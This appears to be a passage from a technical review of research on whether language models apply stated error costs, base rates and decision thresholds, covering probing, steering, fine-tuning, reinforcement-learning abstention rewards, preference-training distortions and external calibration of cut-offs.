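The models' answers seem to contain about as much information about risk as the probes detected. When the prompt gave no error costs, the models caught 88% to 98% of the women with diabetes and wrongly flagged 51% to 72% of the others. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for the two groups, these rates correspond to areas under the ROC curve between 0.79 and 0.85. The models could therefore rank patients by risk reasonably well, so the main problem is the threshold for flagging them.

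The probe perfectly identified which error cost more in the first 30 of Llama-70B's 80 layers. It could have done so from wording, because the two kinds of prompt attach the larger number to different words and early layers largely encode wording. From layer 31, the probe's performance fell by nearly 20%, just as the model's answer became readable. Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with the model combining the costs with the patient's details. It would also be consistent with the model discarding some of the cost information as it settles on an answer.

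Reversing a 20:1 cost ratio for each patient gave better evidence that the cost direction is linked to the answer. In the two larger models, the answer tended to change more for patients where the model's activations moved further along the cost direction, with correlations of up to 0.73 in Qwen-32B and 0.66 in Llama-70B. In the two smaller models, the correlation was negative.

### The mirror and coherence tests

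For the mirror test, Liu and colleagues raised the cost of a miss from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, which should push answers towards HIGH. They then did the reverse, which should push answers towards LOW. They measured the change in the log-odds of HIGH, where an increase of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds. A model passed if the log-odds moved in the expected direction for most patients in both comparisons.

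Each model was tested with three wordings. The original compares "the cost of a false negative" with that of a false positive. Wording A describes missing a patient as N times as costly as flagging one unnecessarily, and wording B describes a missed diagnosis as N "fold more serious" than an unnecessary alert. The table shows five of the 12 combinations.

| Model | Wording | Change when misses cost more (should be positive) | Change when false alarms cost more (should be negative) | Result |
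|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | Original | +0.71 | −0.24 | Pass |
| Qwen-32B | Original | +0.46 | −0.67 | Pass |
| Qwen-32B | B | −1.45 | +0.08 | Fail |
| Qwen-7B | Original | +0.27 | +0.27 | Fail |
| Qwen-7B | B | −0.42 | −0.51 | Fail |

Of the 12 passes, only the two in the table succeeded. Qwen-7B's answers depended on the size of the number but not on which error it described. A larger number pushed the answers towards HIGH with the original wording and towards LOW with wording B.

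Liu and colleagues separate the two effects. The average of the two changes measures the response to a larger number, regardless of which error it applies to, and half their difference measures the response to which error is worse. For Qwen-7B with the original wording, the average is 0.270 and half the difference is −0.002. The response to the number's size was larger in nine of the 12 combinations. Qwen-32B failed differently with wording B, where raising the cost of a miss made HIGH less likely for nearly every patient.

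The count of two depends somewhat on which ratios are compared. When Liu and colleagues compared 10 with 2 instead of 20 with 2, Llama-70B's average changes had the right sign with all three wordings, though only barely with wording A. So its poor results with the paraphrases seem to come largely from the highest ratio.

The coherence test uses all five ratios on each side. For each patient, it checks whether the log-odds of HIGH rise in the right order as the penalty for a miss increases or the penalty for a false alarm decreases. Kendall's tau measures this as the number of pairs of ratios in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Five ratios make ten pairs, so nine right and one wrong gives 0.8. A patient passes if tau is positive on both sides.

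With the original wording, 78% of patients passed in Llama-70B and 85% in Qwen-32B. In the other ten combinations, the figure ranged from 0.1% to 38%. Random orderings without ties would pass about 17% of the time, so several combinations did worse than chance. A model that reacts to the size of the number will do worse than chance because it gets one side right and the other backwards.

The activations showed a similar pattern. In Llama-70B, raising the number from 2 to 20 shifted them in nearly the same direction whichever error it described, at least in the first 30 layers. The directions differed somewhat in later layers, but the shared part still made up 68% to 94% of the shift. The model therefore represented which error was worse and how large the number was, but combined the two only weakly.

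Neither test measures how far the threshold moves, so a model that treated 20:1 as 3:1 could pass both.

### Adding a hint about uncertain cases

Liu and colleagues also added the hint "when uncertain, err towards high" to the cost instruction, with "low" in place of "high" when false alarms were worse. This spread the models' operating points further apart on the ROC plot than the costs alone had. But the points for different cost ratios under the same hint still weren't clearly separated, so the hint didn't make the models distinguish 2:1 from 20:1.

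This is unsurprising, since the model no longer has to work out from the costs which answer to favour when the hint provides it. An operator who tests only whether such a prompt produces more HIGH answers could easily mistake the hint's effect for reasoning about the ratio.

Telling the models that the two errors were equally costly shifted all four towards LOW, by a median of 0.25 to 1.1 in log-odds, even though such a statement should have little effect on the threshold. The shift may be a sensible correction, because without stated costs the models flagged more than half of the women without diabetes. A prompt that states no costs is therefore a different baseline from one that states equal costs.

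### Measuring a default criterion with computed evidence

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlipAct, a test in which a rule computes how strongly the evidence in each question supports a yes. Patient records don't come with such a number. Each question describes a physical problem and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. The questions state no error costs, so the test measures a model's default criterion.

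The rule puts the normal state at zero and scores the action by how much closer it brings the situation to normal:

Evidence score = |state before| − |state after|

A very dry room is at −2. A humidifier adds 2, which brings the room to 0, for a score of 2 − 0 = +2. In a dangerously wet room, at +3, the same humidifier brings the room to +5, for a score of 3 − 5 = −2. An industrial dehumidifier, which removes 3, scores +3 in the wet room and −3 in the dry one. The correct answer is yes when the score is positive. Because each tool appears in both rooms, a model can't do well just by knowing what the tool is for.

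Dong and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's rate of yes answers at each score. The curve's slope measures discrimination, and the score at which the curve crosses 50% is the criterion. A criterion above zero means the model answers yes less often than the rule warrants.

In a test of 44 open models on 1,880 questions, 21 models ran without written reasoning and had a well-determined criterion. Of these, 18 were too reluctant to say yes. The median model said yes to only 47% of helpful actions and to 15% of harmful ones.

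Some of this reluctance comes from a bias toward the word "No". To measure it, Dong and colleagues asked reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where answering no means approving the action. This bias makes a model look reluctant on the original question and eager on the reversed one, so averaging the criteria from the two questions cancels it. Averaging lowered Qwen3.5-9B's criterion from 3.4 to 0.3. The bias explained almost all of the reluctance in four of the 16 models tested this way, but the other 12 remained reluctant after the correction. Hu's moderators had a similar bias toward one answer letter.

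The models' answers depended mostly on whether an action was harmful, not on how much it helped. The median rate of yes answers was 43%, 52% and 46% at scores of 1, 2 and 3, and 40% at a score of zero, where the tool overshoots and leaves the situation no better. The rule doesn't count the trouble or danger of using a tool such as an industrial dehumidifier, and someone who did count it might reasonably require a larger benefit before saying yes. But a model that did this should approve the most helpful actions more often, and the models hardly did.

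The criterion also isn't a general level of caution, since it had almost no correlation with the same models' criteria on three of four other tests of when to act. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria of +2.2 and −1.1, so size doesn't determine it either. Turning on written reasoning moved the criterion towards yes in several larger models, for example from 2.7 to 1.6 in Qwen3.5-27B, without a significant gain in discrimination. The emergency triage experiment also found that a model's default cost ratio could change with its reasoning level.

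### Moving the criterion from inside

Dong and colleagues found a steering direction by training a probe to predict a model's own yes and no answers from its activations. They added this direction to the activations while the model took a different test, When2Call, in which it had to decide whether a request needed a software tool. Mistral-Small-24B's rate of tool calls rose from 37% to 55%. Its accuracy fell by about three points because it made more unnecessary calls as well as more correct ones.

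Steering moved 11 of 16 models significantly towards acting, but only four of those also passed three further checks. The shift had to grow steadily with the strength of the steering, be at least three times as large as the shift from control directions, and keep at least half its size after the researchers removed components linked to refusal, sycophancy and engagement.

The researchers also made the change permanent in four models through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. They trained each model on 940 questions to match the next-token probabilities of a copy of itself with steering switched on, then tested it without steering on 940 others.

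| Model | Criterion before | Criterion after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.33 | −2.11 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.88 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.17 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.47 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

None of the changes in slope was statistically significant, but the estimates for Qwen3-8B and Mistral were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful change. On five other benchmarks, the area under the ROC curve stayed within 0.02 of its original value for all four models, which is stronger evidence that they could still discriminate between classes.

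Shifting the criterion toward acting raised accuracy on the new FlipAct questions by one to five points, because all four models had started out too reluctant to act. On other benchmarks, accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had been too reluctant, but mostly fell where it had already been too ready to act, by about ten points in the worst case.

Much of what the students learned was to prefer "Yes". A model that had become more ready to act should approve more actions under both the original and the reversed questions, but Gemma's approval rate rose by 9 points on the original questions and fell by 11 on the reversed ones. Training also had some broader effect, though a modest one. On two benchmarks without a yes-or-no answer, two distilled models moved further towards acting than models trained only to favour "Yes".

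These experiments show that how well a model discriminates doesn't determine its criterion. But the researchers chose the direction and strength of the steering, so the results don't establish that a model can set its own criterion from a cost ratio. Adding a constant to the score of one answer token, chosen using fifty labelled examples, generally worked as well as steering.

### How post-training changes the use of a stated base rate

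A base rate should affect a decision in the same way as a cost ratio, since the best threshold depends on their product. A statement that raises the odds of a positive 16-fold should therefore move decisions as much as a 16-fold increase in the cost of a miss.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this with German texts written by people or by AI systems. Laubrock told the models in the prompt that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from AI. Those shares are odds of 1:4 and 4:1, so a model that applied Bayes' rule would multiply its odds of answering "AI" by 16 when the stated share rose from 20% to 80%. Laubrock compared six base models, trained only to predict text, with the assistants that developers made from them through further training (post-training).

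The base models multiplied their odds by only about 1.2 to 4. After post-training, five of the six overreacted, multiplying them by between 39 and roughly 56,000. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, still multiplied them by only about 3.4. The multiplier also depended heavily on wording. When the sentence gave the human share first, Gemma 3 4B's multiplier fell from about 42,000 to about 270.

The largest multipliers exaggerate the problem because post-trained models give more extreme probabilities in general, so their odds also vary more from one text to another. Relative to that variation, the base rate shifted the base models' odds by 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations and the post-trained models' odds by 2.0 to 5.3. Post-training usually increased the base rate's influence relative to the text's, but by much less than the raw odds suggest.

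The stated base rate mostly changed the criterion. It shifted answers towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, and in the other 24 the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both base rates. Discrimination changed a little, in no consistent direction.

Cacioli had less success changing the criterion with instructions. System prompts that asked two small models to be liberal or conservative produced no graded shift. The conservative prompt moved the criterion by at most 0.11 and lowered discrimination by 0.11 to 0.25. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, moved the criterion more but also changed the area under the ROC curve, so neither method cleanly adjusted the threshold.

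Cacioli also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. Their criteria differed by 0.48, while their discrimination differed by only 0.055, measured with a version of d′ that allows the two distributions to have unequal widths. Cacioli suggests that instruction tuning mainly changes the criterion. But the area under the ROC curve was 0.836 for the base model and 0.773 for the tuned one, so the size of the change in discrimination depends on the measure.

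### When readable information doesn't affect the answer

Sometimes a model's output scores contain information that its written answers don't show because its threshold is wrong. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered yes on every trial, so its written answers didn't distinguish the cases. But the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" separated them with an area under the ROC curve of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for a probe of its activations. Correcting the threshold would therefore recover most of the information in the activations.

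On Laubrock's texts, probes separated human from AI writing well, but the models' answers were often near chance or even ranked the texts backwards. Changing the threshold cannot fix a backwards ranking. Uncertainty scores from token probabilities can also be misleading. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), one such score was slightly worse than chance at predicting failures in Llama models.

A successful probe may also be detecting something other than the concept the researcher had in mind. Classifiers that only counted words separated Laubrock's texts at least as well as the probes did. A probe trained on newspaper articles ranked chat messages the wrong way round, because features typical of AI writing in one set were typical of human writing in the other. Probes for cost direction carry the same risk, since the prompts they distinguish contain the same words in different arrangements.

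Training can sometimes make a model's answers reflect information that probes can already read from its internal representations. Laubrock found that probes could tell true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, including several base models whose answers hardly reflected the difference. Post-training corrected those answers. This doesn't show whether post-training can do the same for stated costs, but supervised training on cost-based decisions tests that directly.

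Liu and colleagues didn't steer or replace activations, so they can't tell whether the cost direction they found affects the answer. They also probed only the last position of the prompt and could have missed information elsewhere. They used one dataset with eight measurements per patient, which is a narrow test of clinical judgement.

Most of the models in these studies are small, old or both, and most had to answer without writing anything first. Some stronger models followed stated cost ratios closely in emergency triage, usually with written reasoning. A model that writes out the costs and the threshold can use that text when it decides, so a probe at the end of the prompt would miss much of the calculation. Liu and colleagues propose probing reasoning models as they write, to see how cost information enters the reasoning.

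## Fine-tuning models to apply stated costs

A model given error costs in a prompt relies on what it has already learned about using them. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of the desired behaviour, could teach it directly how to apply them. Dong and colleagues' distilled models don't test this, because a model that reasons about costs has to adjust its decision threshold to the costs stated in the prompt.

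Many operators need a small model because their data can't leave the premises or because each call has to be cheap and fast. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues trained three Gemma 4 models with 5.1 to 12 billion parameters and three Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 9 billion.

### One case in forty versions

They took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions, spam and machine failures, and described each case in prose. They then combined each case with five cost ratios (10:1, 5:1, 1:1, 1:5 and 1:10) and eight wordings, so every case has 40 prompts with identical evidence. The wordings fall into four classes, and the table shows how each class presents a 10:1 ratio, which sets the threshold at 0.091.

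| Class | Wordings | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Intervention, insurance | Pay 100 now, or lose 1,100 if the event happens |
| Speculation | Bet, trade | Risk 100 to gain 1,000 if the event happens |
| Sure or uncertain payment | Contingency fee, holding out for a better offer | Take 100 for certain, or 1,100 only if the event happens |
| Bare ratio | Losses, rewards | One mistake costs, or one correct choice earns, ten times as much as the other |

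For the student who has passed none of nine courses, support costs 100 in the intervention wording, and a dropout without support causes a loss of 1,100. Support costs 100 whether or not the student would have dropped out, so a miss costs 1,000 more than the correct decision. The threshold is 100/(100 + 1,000), or 0.091. A model that put the two stated numbers straight into the formula would get 100/1,200, or 0.083.

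Suppose the model's five probabilities from prompts without costs average 0.60. In the decision prompt, it reports 0.45 and chooses HOLD, which means no support. The first error is that it lowered its estimate by 0.15 although the evidence stayed the same. The second is that it chose the action with the higher expected cost, even using the lower estimate. At 0.45, holding has an expected cost of 0.45 × 1,000 = 450, compared with 0.55 × 100 = 55 for intervening. If it had reported 0.45 and intervened, it would have made only the first error.

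To separate the first error from random variation in the replies, Yamin and colleagues calculate how large the average gap would be from noise alone:

floor = √(2/π) × √(σ₁² + σ₂²/5)

Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of the probability reported with a decision, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of a single estimate made without costs. If both are 0.08, the floor is about 0.07. They subtract the square of the floor from the square of the measured gap and take the square root. A gap of 0.15 therefore leaves √(0.15² − 0.07²), or about 0.13, as the shift that the payoffs caused.

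### Targets from the model's own beliefs

Each training example pairs a prompt with a target, which consists of the model's average probability from the cost-free queries and the action with the lowest expected cost at that probability. For the student, the target would be 0.60 and INTERVENE, even if the student actually graduated. The targets don't use the recorded outcomes because the aim is to teach the model how to choose an action from its estimate.

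Yamin and colleagues trained one set of models to give only the probability and the action, and another set to reason in writing first. For the second set, they used the model's own reasoning from when it was prompted without costs, choosing the reply whose probability was closest to the model's average. They then changed the final probability to that average and added a calculation using the payoffs given in the prompt.

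They kept five datasets out of training, including ones on heart disease, wildfires and gamma-ray detection. They also trained eight versions of each model in each style, omitting two wordings from the training of each version. In half of the versions, the two omitted wordings made up a whole class, so the training might have included no bets or trades. In the other half, the training still included a wording closely related to each omitted one.

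### How far the training carried over

Before training, when the models had to answer directly, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted their own stated probabilities. Choosing actions at random would contradict them half the time. Larger models were hardly better. The payoffs also shifted the models' stated probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond what noise explains.

Some models did not need fine-tuning if the prompt asked them to reason in writing and compare expected values. With that prompt, Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models contradicted themselves only 5% to 8% of the time, while the smaller models still did so 15% to 50% of the time, even with a worked example in the prompt. Several models in the triage experiment likewise applied stated costs only when they could reason first.

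Training on direct answers reduced these contradictions in every model, and training with written reasoning usually reduced them further. On familiar wordings, the three strongest models with written reasoning erred less than 2% of the time.

The trained models handled new subjects well. After direct training, five of the six had error rates on unseen datasets within three percentage points of their rates on familiar ones, and the sixth did better on the unseen datasets. The models had much more trouble with new payoff structures. When training had left out a whole class of wordings, the directly trained models erred on 16% to 43% of that class. With written reasoning, three of the trained models (Gemma E4B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B) did worse on an unfamiliar class than their untrained versions did with a plain reasoning prompt. Operators of these three models may do better without the fine-tuning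 if they can't predict how the costs will be worded.

The stability of the probabilities showed the opposite pattern. Direct training cut the excess shift to between 0.02 and 0.12. The excess shift rose by at most 0.02 with new wordings but doubled or tripled with new subjects. For Gemma 12B and Qwen 9B, a plain reasoning prompt kept the probabilities about as steady as training with written reasoning did.

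Yamin and colleagues tested the models on new subjects and wordings but on the same cost ratios used in training, and the certain amount in the priced wordings was always 100. A directly trained model could therefore have learned that a possible loss of 1,100 means "act" without working out any threshold, and the tests don't show what it would do at 3:1 or 50:1. A model could also do well on these ratios by knowing only which error is worse. At the four unequal ratios, a model that always acted when misses were worse and always held when false alarms were worse would contradict itself only at probabilities below 0.167 or above 0.833. These shortcuts are less of a concern for the models that write out the calculation.

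### Recognising a missing cost

Operators often leave a cost out of the prompt. To test whether models notice, Yamin and colleagues replaced the sentence about one or both error costs with an irrelevant one of similar length. In the student's case, "The intervention takes about 45 minutes to carry out" replaced the cost of unnecessary support. The prompt still gave the cost of a missed dropout, but the threshold depends on both costs. The correct response was to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. Half of the prompts were complete, and the model had to choose whether the false-alarm cost, the miss cost, both or neither was missing.

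Untrained models that answered directly chose the right option 11% to 43% of the time. Always choosing "neither" would have scored 50%, so some of their errors must have come from reporting gaps in complete prompts or giving unusable answers. Reasoning prompts helped the larger models, but none exceeded 87%.

Training fixed most of this, but a single model had trouble doing both tasks, checking the prompt and making the decision. Yamin and colleagues therefore combined two trained models in a routed system. The first answers directly and checks whether the prompt gives both costs. If either is missing, it reports what is missing and stops. Otherwise it passes the case to the second model, which was trained only on complete prompts and reasons in writing.

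| System | Right about what is missing | Complete cases where the action contradicts the belief | Right on both counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, direct answers | 85% to 99.7% | 12% to 27% | 78% to 94% |
| One model, written reasoning | 59% to 93% | 9% to 50% | Lower than direct answers for every model |
| Routed system | 85% to 99.7% | 2% to 18% | 88% to 99% for five of the six models |

For the smallest Gemma model, the routed system came within two points of the single directly trained one.

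Missing costs are harder to notice in practice than in this test, because the test prompt asks whether a cost is missing. The scoring is also stricter than common sense, since most people would guess that 45 minutes of an adviser's time costs less than a dropout and would offer the support. Moderation prompts rarely state any costs, so a model that declined to decide whenever a cost was missing would be of little use for moderation.

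### Why a fixed reward fixes the threshold

Supervised fine-tuning needs a correct action for every example, while reinforcement learning needs only a reward. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Most of this work concerns models that may decline to answer a question.

*TruthRL* (2025) gives a correct answer +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average reward for an answer with probability p of being correct is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so answering is better than abstaining only if p is above 0.5. Training with this reward gives the model no reason to require more confidence before answering when a prompt makes errors ten times as costly.

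Pan and colleagues see the fixed threshold as a weakness and derive a different reward for abstaining, 1 − 2p, which is high on hard questions and negative on easy ones. This strengthens the incentive to abstain on hard questions and to answer easy ones, but it doesn't move the threshold, because 1 − 2p is greater than the expected reward for answering, 2p − 1, only when p is below 0.5.

Rewards for abstaining can also backfire early in training, when the model still fails many questions. If its attempts at a question are a mix of wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score above average, and the model may learn to abstain on everything. Once it does, every attempt earns the same reward, so the rewards provide no training signal. *KARL* (2026) describes this collapse as irreversible under the +1, 0, −1 reward, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026)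 deals with the same failure under error penalties.

Fixed payoffs also set the threshold when a model judges outside content. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two small code models to call a program CORRECT or BUGGY. CORRECT always earned a reward b, because that verdict wasn't checked. BUGGY earned r, but only if the model also gave an input on which the program failed. If a model finds such an input for a share p of the buggy programs it flags, flagging a program that is certainly buggy earns p × r on average, which is more than b only when pr/b is above 1. In these and five other experimental conditions, no training run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model giving the unchecked verdict nearly every time.

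Raising the reward for BUGGY eventually hurt accuracy on correct programs, and when pr/b was 3, both code models called about half of them buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to training updates on buggy programs that also affect how the models classify correct ones. The threshold rule also predicts some of these errors. If a program has a probability q of being buggy, flagging it is worthwhile when q × p × r is greater than b. At a ratio of 3, that includes every program with more than a one-in-three chance of being buggy.

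### Putting the penalty in the prompt during training

One way to get different thresholds is to train a separate model for each penalty. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) first found that 11 frontier models almost never abstained on school maths problems, even when the prompt set the penalty for a wrong answer at 100. They then trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B on harder maths problems, with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a different error penalty for each copy.

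| Penalty in training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

The copy trained with a penalty of 10 gave up about 7.6 correct answers for each additional error it avoided, compared with the copy trained at 5. That trade is worthwhile at a penalty of 10 but not at 5, as it should be. Results for the smaller steps are less consistent. Between penalties of 1 and 2, the model gave up about nine correct answers per error avoided, which is a bad trade at a penalty of 2. On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made a smaller model abstain on everything.

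Mohamadi and colleagues then trained a single model on prompts that stated the penalty, which was drawn at random from the same five values. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better. If a model's answers don't depend on the stated penalty, its average reward is the same as under that constant penalty, so training can easily lead to a single compromise threshold (here 3.6/4.6, or 0.78).

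Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had even less success in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They stated a threshold t between 0 and 1 in each training prompt and penalized wrong answers by the matching amount, t/(1 − t). The resulting 4-billion-parameter model abstained about equally often whatever t was. It abstained on some questions even at t = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues concluded that training on many thresholds at once was too noisy for the model to learn a coherent strategy.

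*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more specific cause. GRPO, the training method that Wu and colleagues used, scores each answer by subtracting the average reward for a group of answers to the same question, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the answers in a group are wrong and half are abstentions. Their rewards are −1 and 0 at t = 0.5, and −9 and 0 at t = 0.9. In both cases, the wrong answers score −1 and the abstentions +1, so the scores don't reflect the size of the penalty. They reflect it only when the group also contains a correct answer, and such groups were rare.

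He and colleagues removed the division. Penalties near t = 1 then became large enough to destabilize training, so the researchers gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds during training. Scaling a correct answer's reward and an error's penalty by the same factor leaves the best threshold unchanged.

With these changes, a single 4-billion-parameter model did abstain more often when the prompt stated a higher threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from 19% to 49% and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks. On competition maths, the abstention rate rose steadily even when the threshold increased in steps of 0.01, and it kept rising up to a threshold of 0.95, although training had used thresholds only up to 0.90. When He and colleagues put the division back, the abstention rate no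 longer changed with the threshold.

This suggests that the earlier failures came from a flaw in the training method rather than a limit on what one model can learn. Moon's threshold-trained model, which learned from supervised examples, also supports this interpretation. But the division may not explain Mohamadi and colleagues' weak result, since they trained at least their logic-puzzle models with a variant of GRPO that omits it. The new model is also still overconfident on some benchmarks, with an average accuracy of 81% at a threshold of 0.9. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, its accuracy stayed far below the stated threshold.

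A second method is to train a model to state its confidence and apply the threshold afterwards. All three groups either compared their own approach with this method or adopted it. In He and colleagues' tests, it scored slightly better than the prompt-controlled model at 4 billion parameters and slightly worse at 30 billion. Mohamadi and colleagues' separate models beat the second method by 0.19 points per question at a penalty of 10. About a third of that lead seems to come from combining a high threshold, 0.909, with coarse confidence scores. Lowering the threshold to 0.83 would have let through a large batch of answers that were about 92% correct.

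### Preference training can distort the probabilities

Chatbot developers also use preference training, in which a judge picks the better of two outputs and the model learns to favour it. But these preferences don't show how often either outcome occurs, and a cost-based threshold depends on that frequency.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to predict what happens when a simulated robot arm pushes a cube past an object it shouldn't touch. The model gave probabilities for 12 outcomes, nine of them hazards, and its hazard probabilities were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average. The researchers then continued training with the Bradley-Terry method, a standard way to learn from comparisons, which makes each winner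 more probable relative to the loser. A truthful judge chose the winners by picking whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to what had happened.

An outcome that never happens can win such comparisons. Suppose a cube stops on the left in half of the trials and on the right in the other half, but never in the middle. Whenever it stops on the right, the middle is a closer guess than the left, so the middle beats the left in half of the trials. It likewise beats the right in half of the trials, and left and right each beat the other in half. The method therefore gives all three outcomes a probability of one third, including the middle.

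In the robot task, the extra training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that hadn't occurred in any of the 80 simulated runs of the same push. In one case, the model put the chance of a hazard at 36.7% when the actual chance was 20.0%. The threshold for rejecting a push, chosen before the extra training, was 23%, so the robot would have wrongly rejected this one. Such false alarms rose from 1.7% of cases to about 13%. A successful push was worth 1 point, and the false alarms lost the model about 3 points per 100 decisions compared with a model that learned from the same comparisons by a method that accounted for the judge's rule.

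The model still ranked pushes by risk about as well as before. Raising the threshold to between 0.42 and 0.46 recovered the loss. But finding the new threshold required true outcomes, which the comparisons were supposed to replace.

The harm also depends on the relative costs and on which outcomes count as hazards. When a hazard was nine times as bad as a success was good, the inflated probabilities acted as a safety margin and mostly helped compared with the other method. Much of the loss came from physically impossible outcomes that counted as hazards, and without them the loss averaged less than 1 point per 100 decisions. Shi and colleagues tested one small model on one simulated task. They also left out the reference model that direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, uses to limit how much training changes a model. Their result shows that training on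 truthful comparisons can make good probabilities worse, but not that this has happened in deployed chatbots.

Evidence from ordinary classification is consistent with this. For *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same seven tasks by different methods and measured the probabilities of the answer labels. Supervised fine-tuning cut the average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.806 to 0.879, while GRPO and DPO made the probabilities less reliable. Xie and colleagues explain that supervised training teaches a model how often each label is right, whereas DPO widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers, which pushes probabilities towards the extremes. An operator who has set a threshold on a model's probabilities should therefore recheck it after any further training.

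### Coherent decisions from inaccurate beliefs

Yamin and colleagues test only coherence, so a model with distorted probabilities could still get a perfect score. Suppose a model gives the failing student a 5% chance of dropping out. Withholding support is then coherent, because 5% is below the threshold of 9.1%. But if 60% of students with such a record drop out, withholding support costs 600 per student on average, compared with 40 for offering it. Fine-tuning on the model's own beliefs would teach it to give the 5% estimate more consistently.

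As an alternative to stating the threshold in the prompt, Wu and colleagues trained the model to estimate its chance of being right. The model reported a confidence p with each answer and received a reward of 2p − p² if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. If the answer's true chance of being right is q, the average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when the reported confidence p equals q.

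After this training on maths problems, the area under the ROC curve for the model's confidence rose from 0.72 to 0.90 on a hard maths test. On SimpleQA, which was unlike the training problems, it rose from 0.56 to 0.70. But the calibration error on SimpleQA was still 0.46 and the model got only 6% of the questions right, so its confidence must have averaged around 50%. A model that applied every stated penalty perfectly to those confidence scores would still answer far too often.

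## Setting the threshold outside the model

An operator can also withhold the error costs from the model. The model scores each case, and ordinary code compares the score with a cut-off that reflects the costs. The code applies the cut-off correctly every time, so the result depends on how good the scores are and where the operator sets the cut-off.

### Fitting a cut-off on labelled cases

The operator collects cases like those the classifier will see, has people label them, and runs the model to get a score for each. A program then tries many cut-offs, counts the errors at each one and picks the cut-off with the lowest total cost. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labelled posts are harmful, and the counts are as follows:

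| Flag at or above | Misses | False alarms | Total cost at 10:1 | Total cost at 3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 25 | 225 | 85 |
| 0.20 | 11 | 60 | 170 | 93 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 95 | 145 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 210 | 240 | 219 |

At a cost ratio of 10:1, the best of these cut-offs is 0.05, with a cost of 145. The cost on new posts would probably be a little higher, because the program picked the cut-off that did best on these particular posts. The operator therefore needs a second set of labelled posts to measure the real cost. If the cost ratio later changes to 3:1, the operator can use the same counts to find the new best cut-off, 0.50, without new labels or queries.

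The table also helps an operator who can't name a cost ratio. Lowering the cut-off from 0.20 to 0.05 catches six more harmful posts but flags 35 more harmless ones. Many people would find it easier to accept or reject that trade than to say how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

### Why calibration matters more when costs are unequal

With calibrated scores, the operator could skip the search and use p∗ as the threshold, which is 0.091 for a 10:1 cost ratio. But language models are often overconfident, and overconfidence that is harmless at a threshold of 0.5 can do a lot of harm at 0.091.

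Suppose a model needs temperature scaling with a temperature of 3, and it gives a post a raw score of 0.05. The log-odds are ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94. Dividing by 3 gives −0.98, or a probability of 0.27. The raw and corrected scores are both below 0.5, so with equal costs the post passes either way. If missing a violation costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, the post passes under the raw score but is flagged under the corrected one. If the corrected score is right, passing the post has an expected cost of 2.7, compared with 0.73 for flagging it.

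Dividing the log-odds by 3 takes the cube root of the odds, so a corrected probability of 0.091 (odds of 1:10) corresponds to a raw probability of about 0.001 (odds of 1:1,000). Code that applied p∗ to the raw scores would wrongly pass every post that scored between 0.001 and 0.091. A temperature of 3 is mild compared with those fitted to Hu's moderators, which went up to 9.0.

Overconfidence can cancel the whole benefit of a lower threshold. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives the example of a patient with a 40% chance of osteoarthritis. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/3, so the patient should be classified as positive. An overconfident model that triples the log-odds outputs a probability of 0.229, which is below the threshold, so the patient is classified as negative, as they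 would be with a threshold of 0.5.

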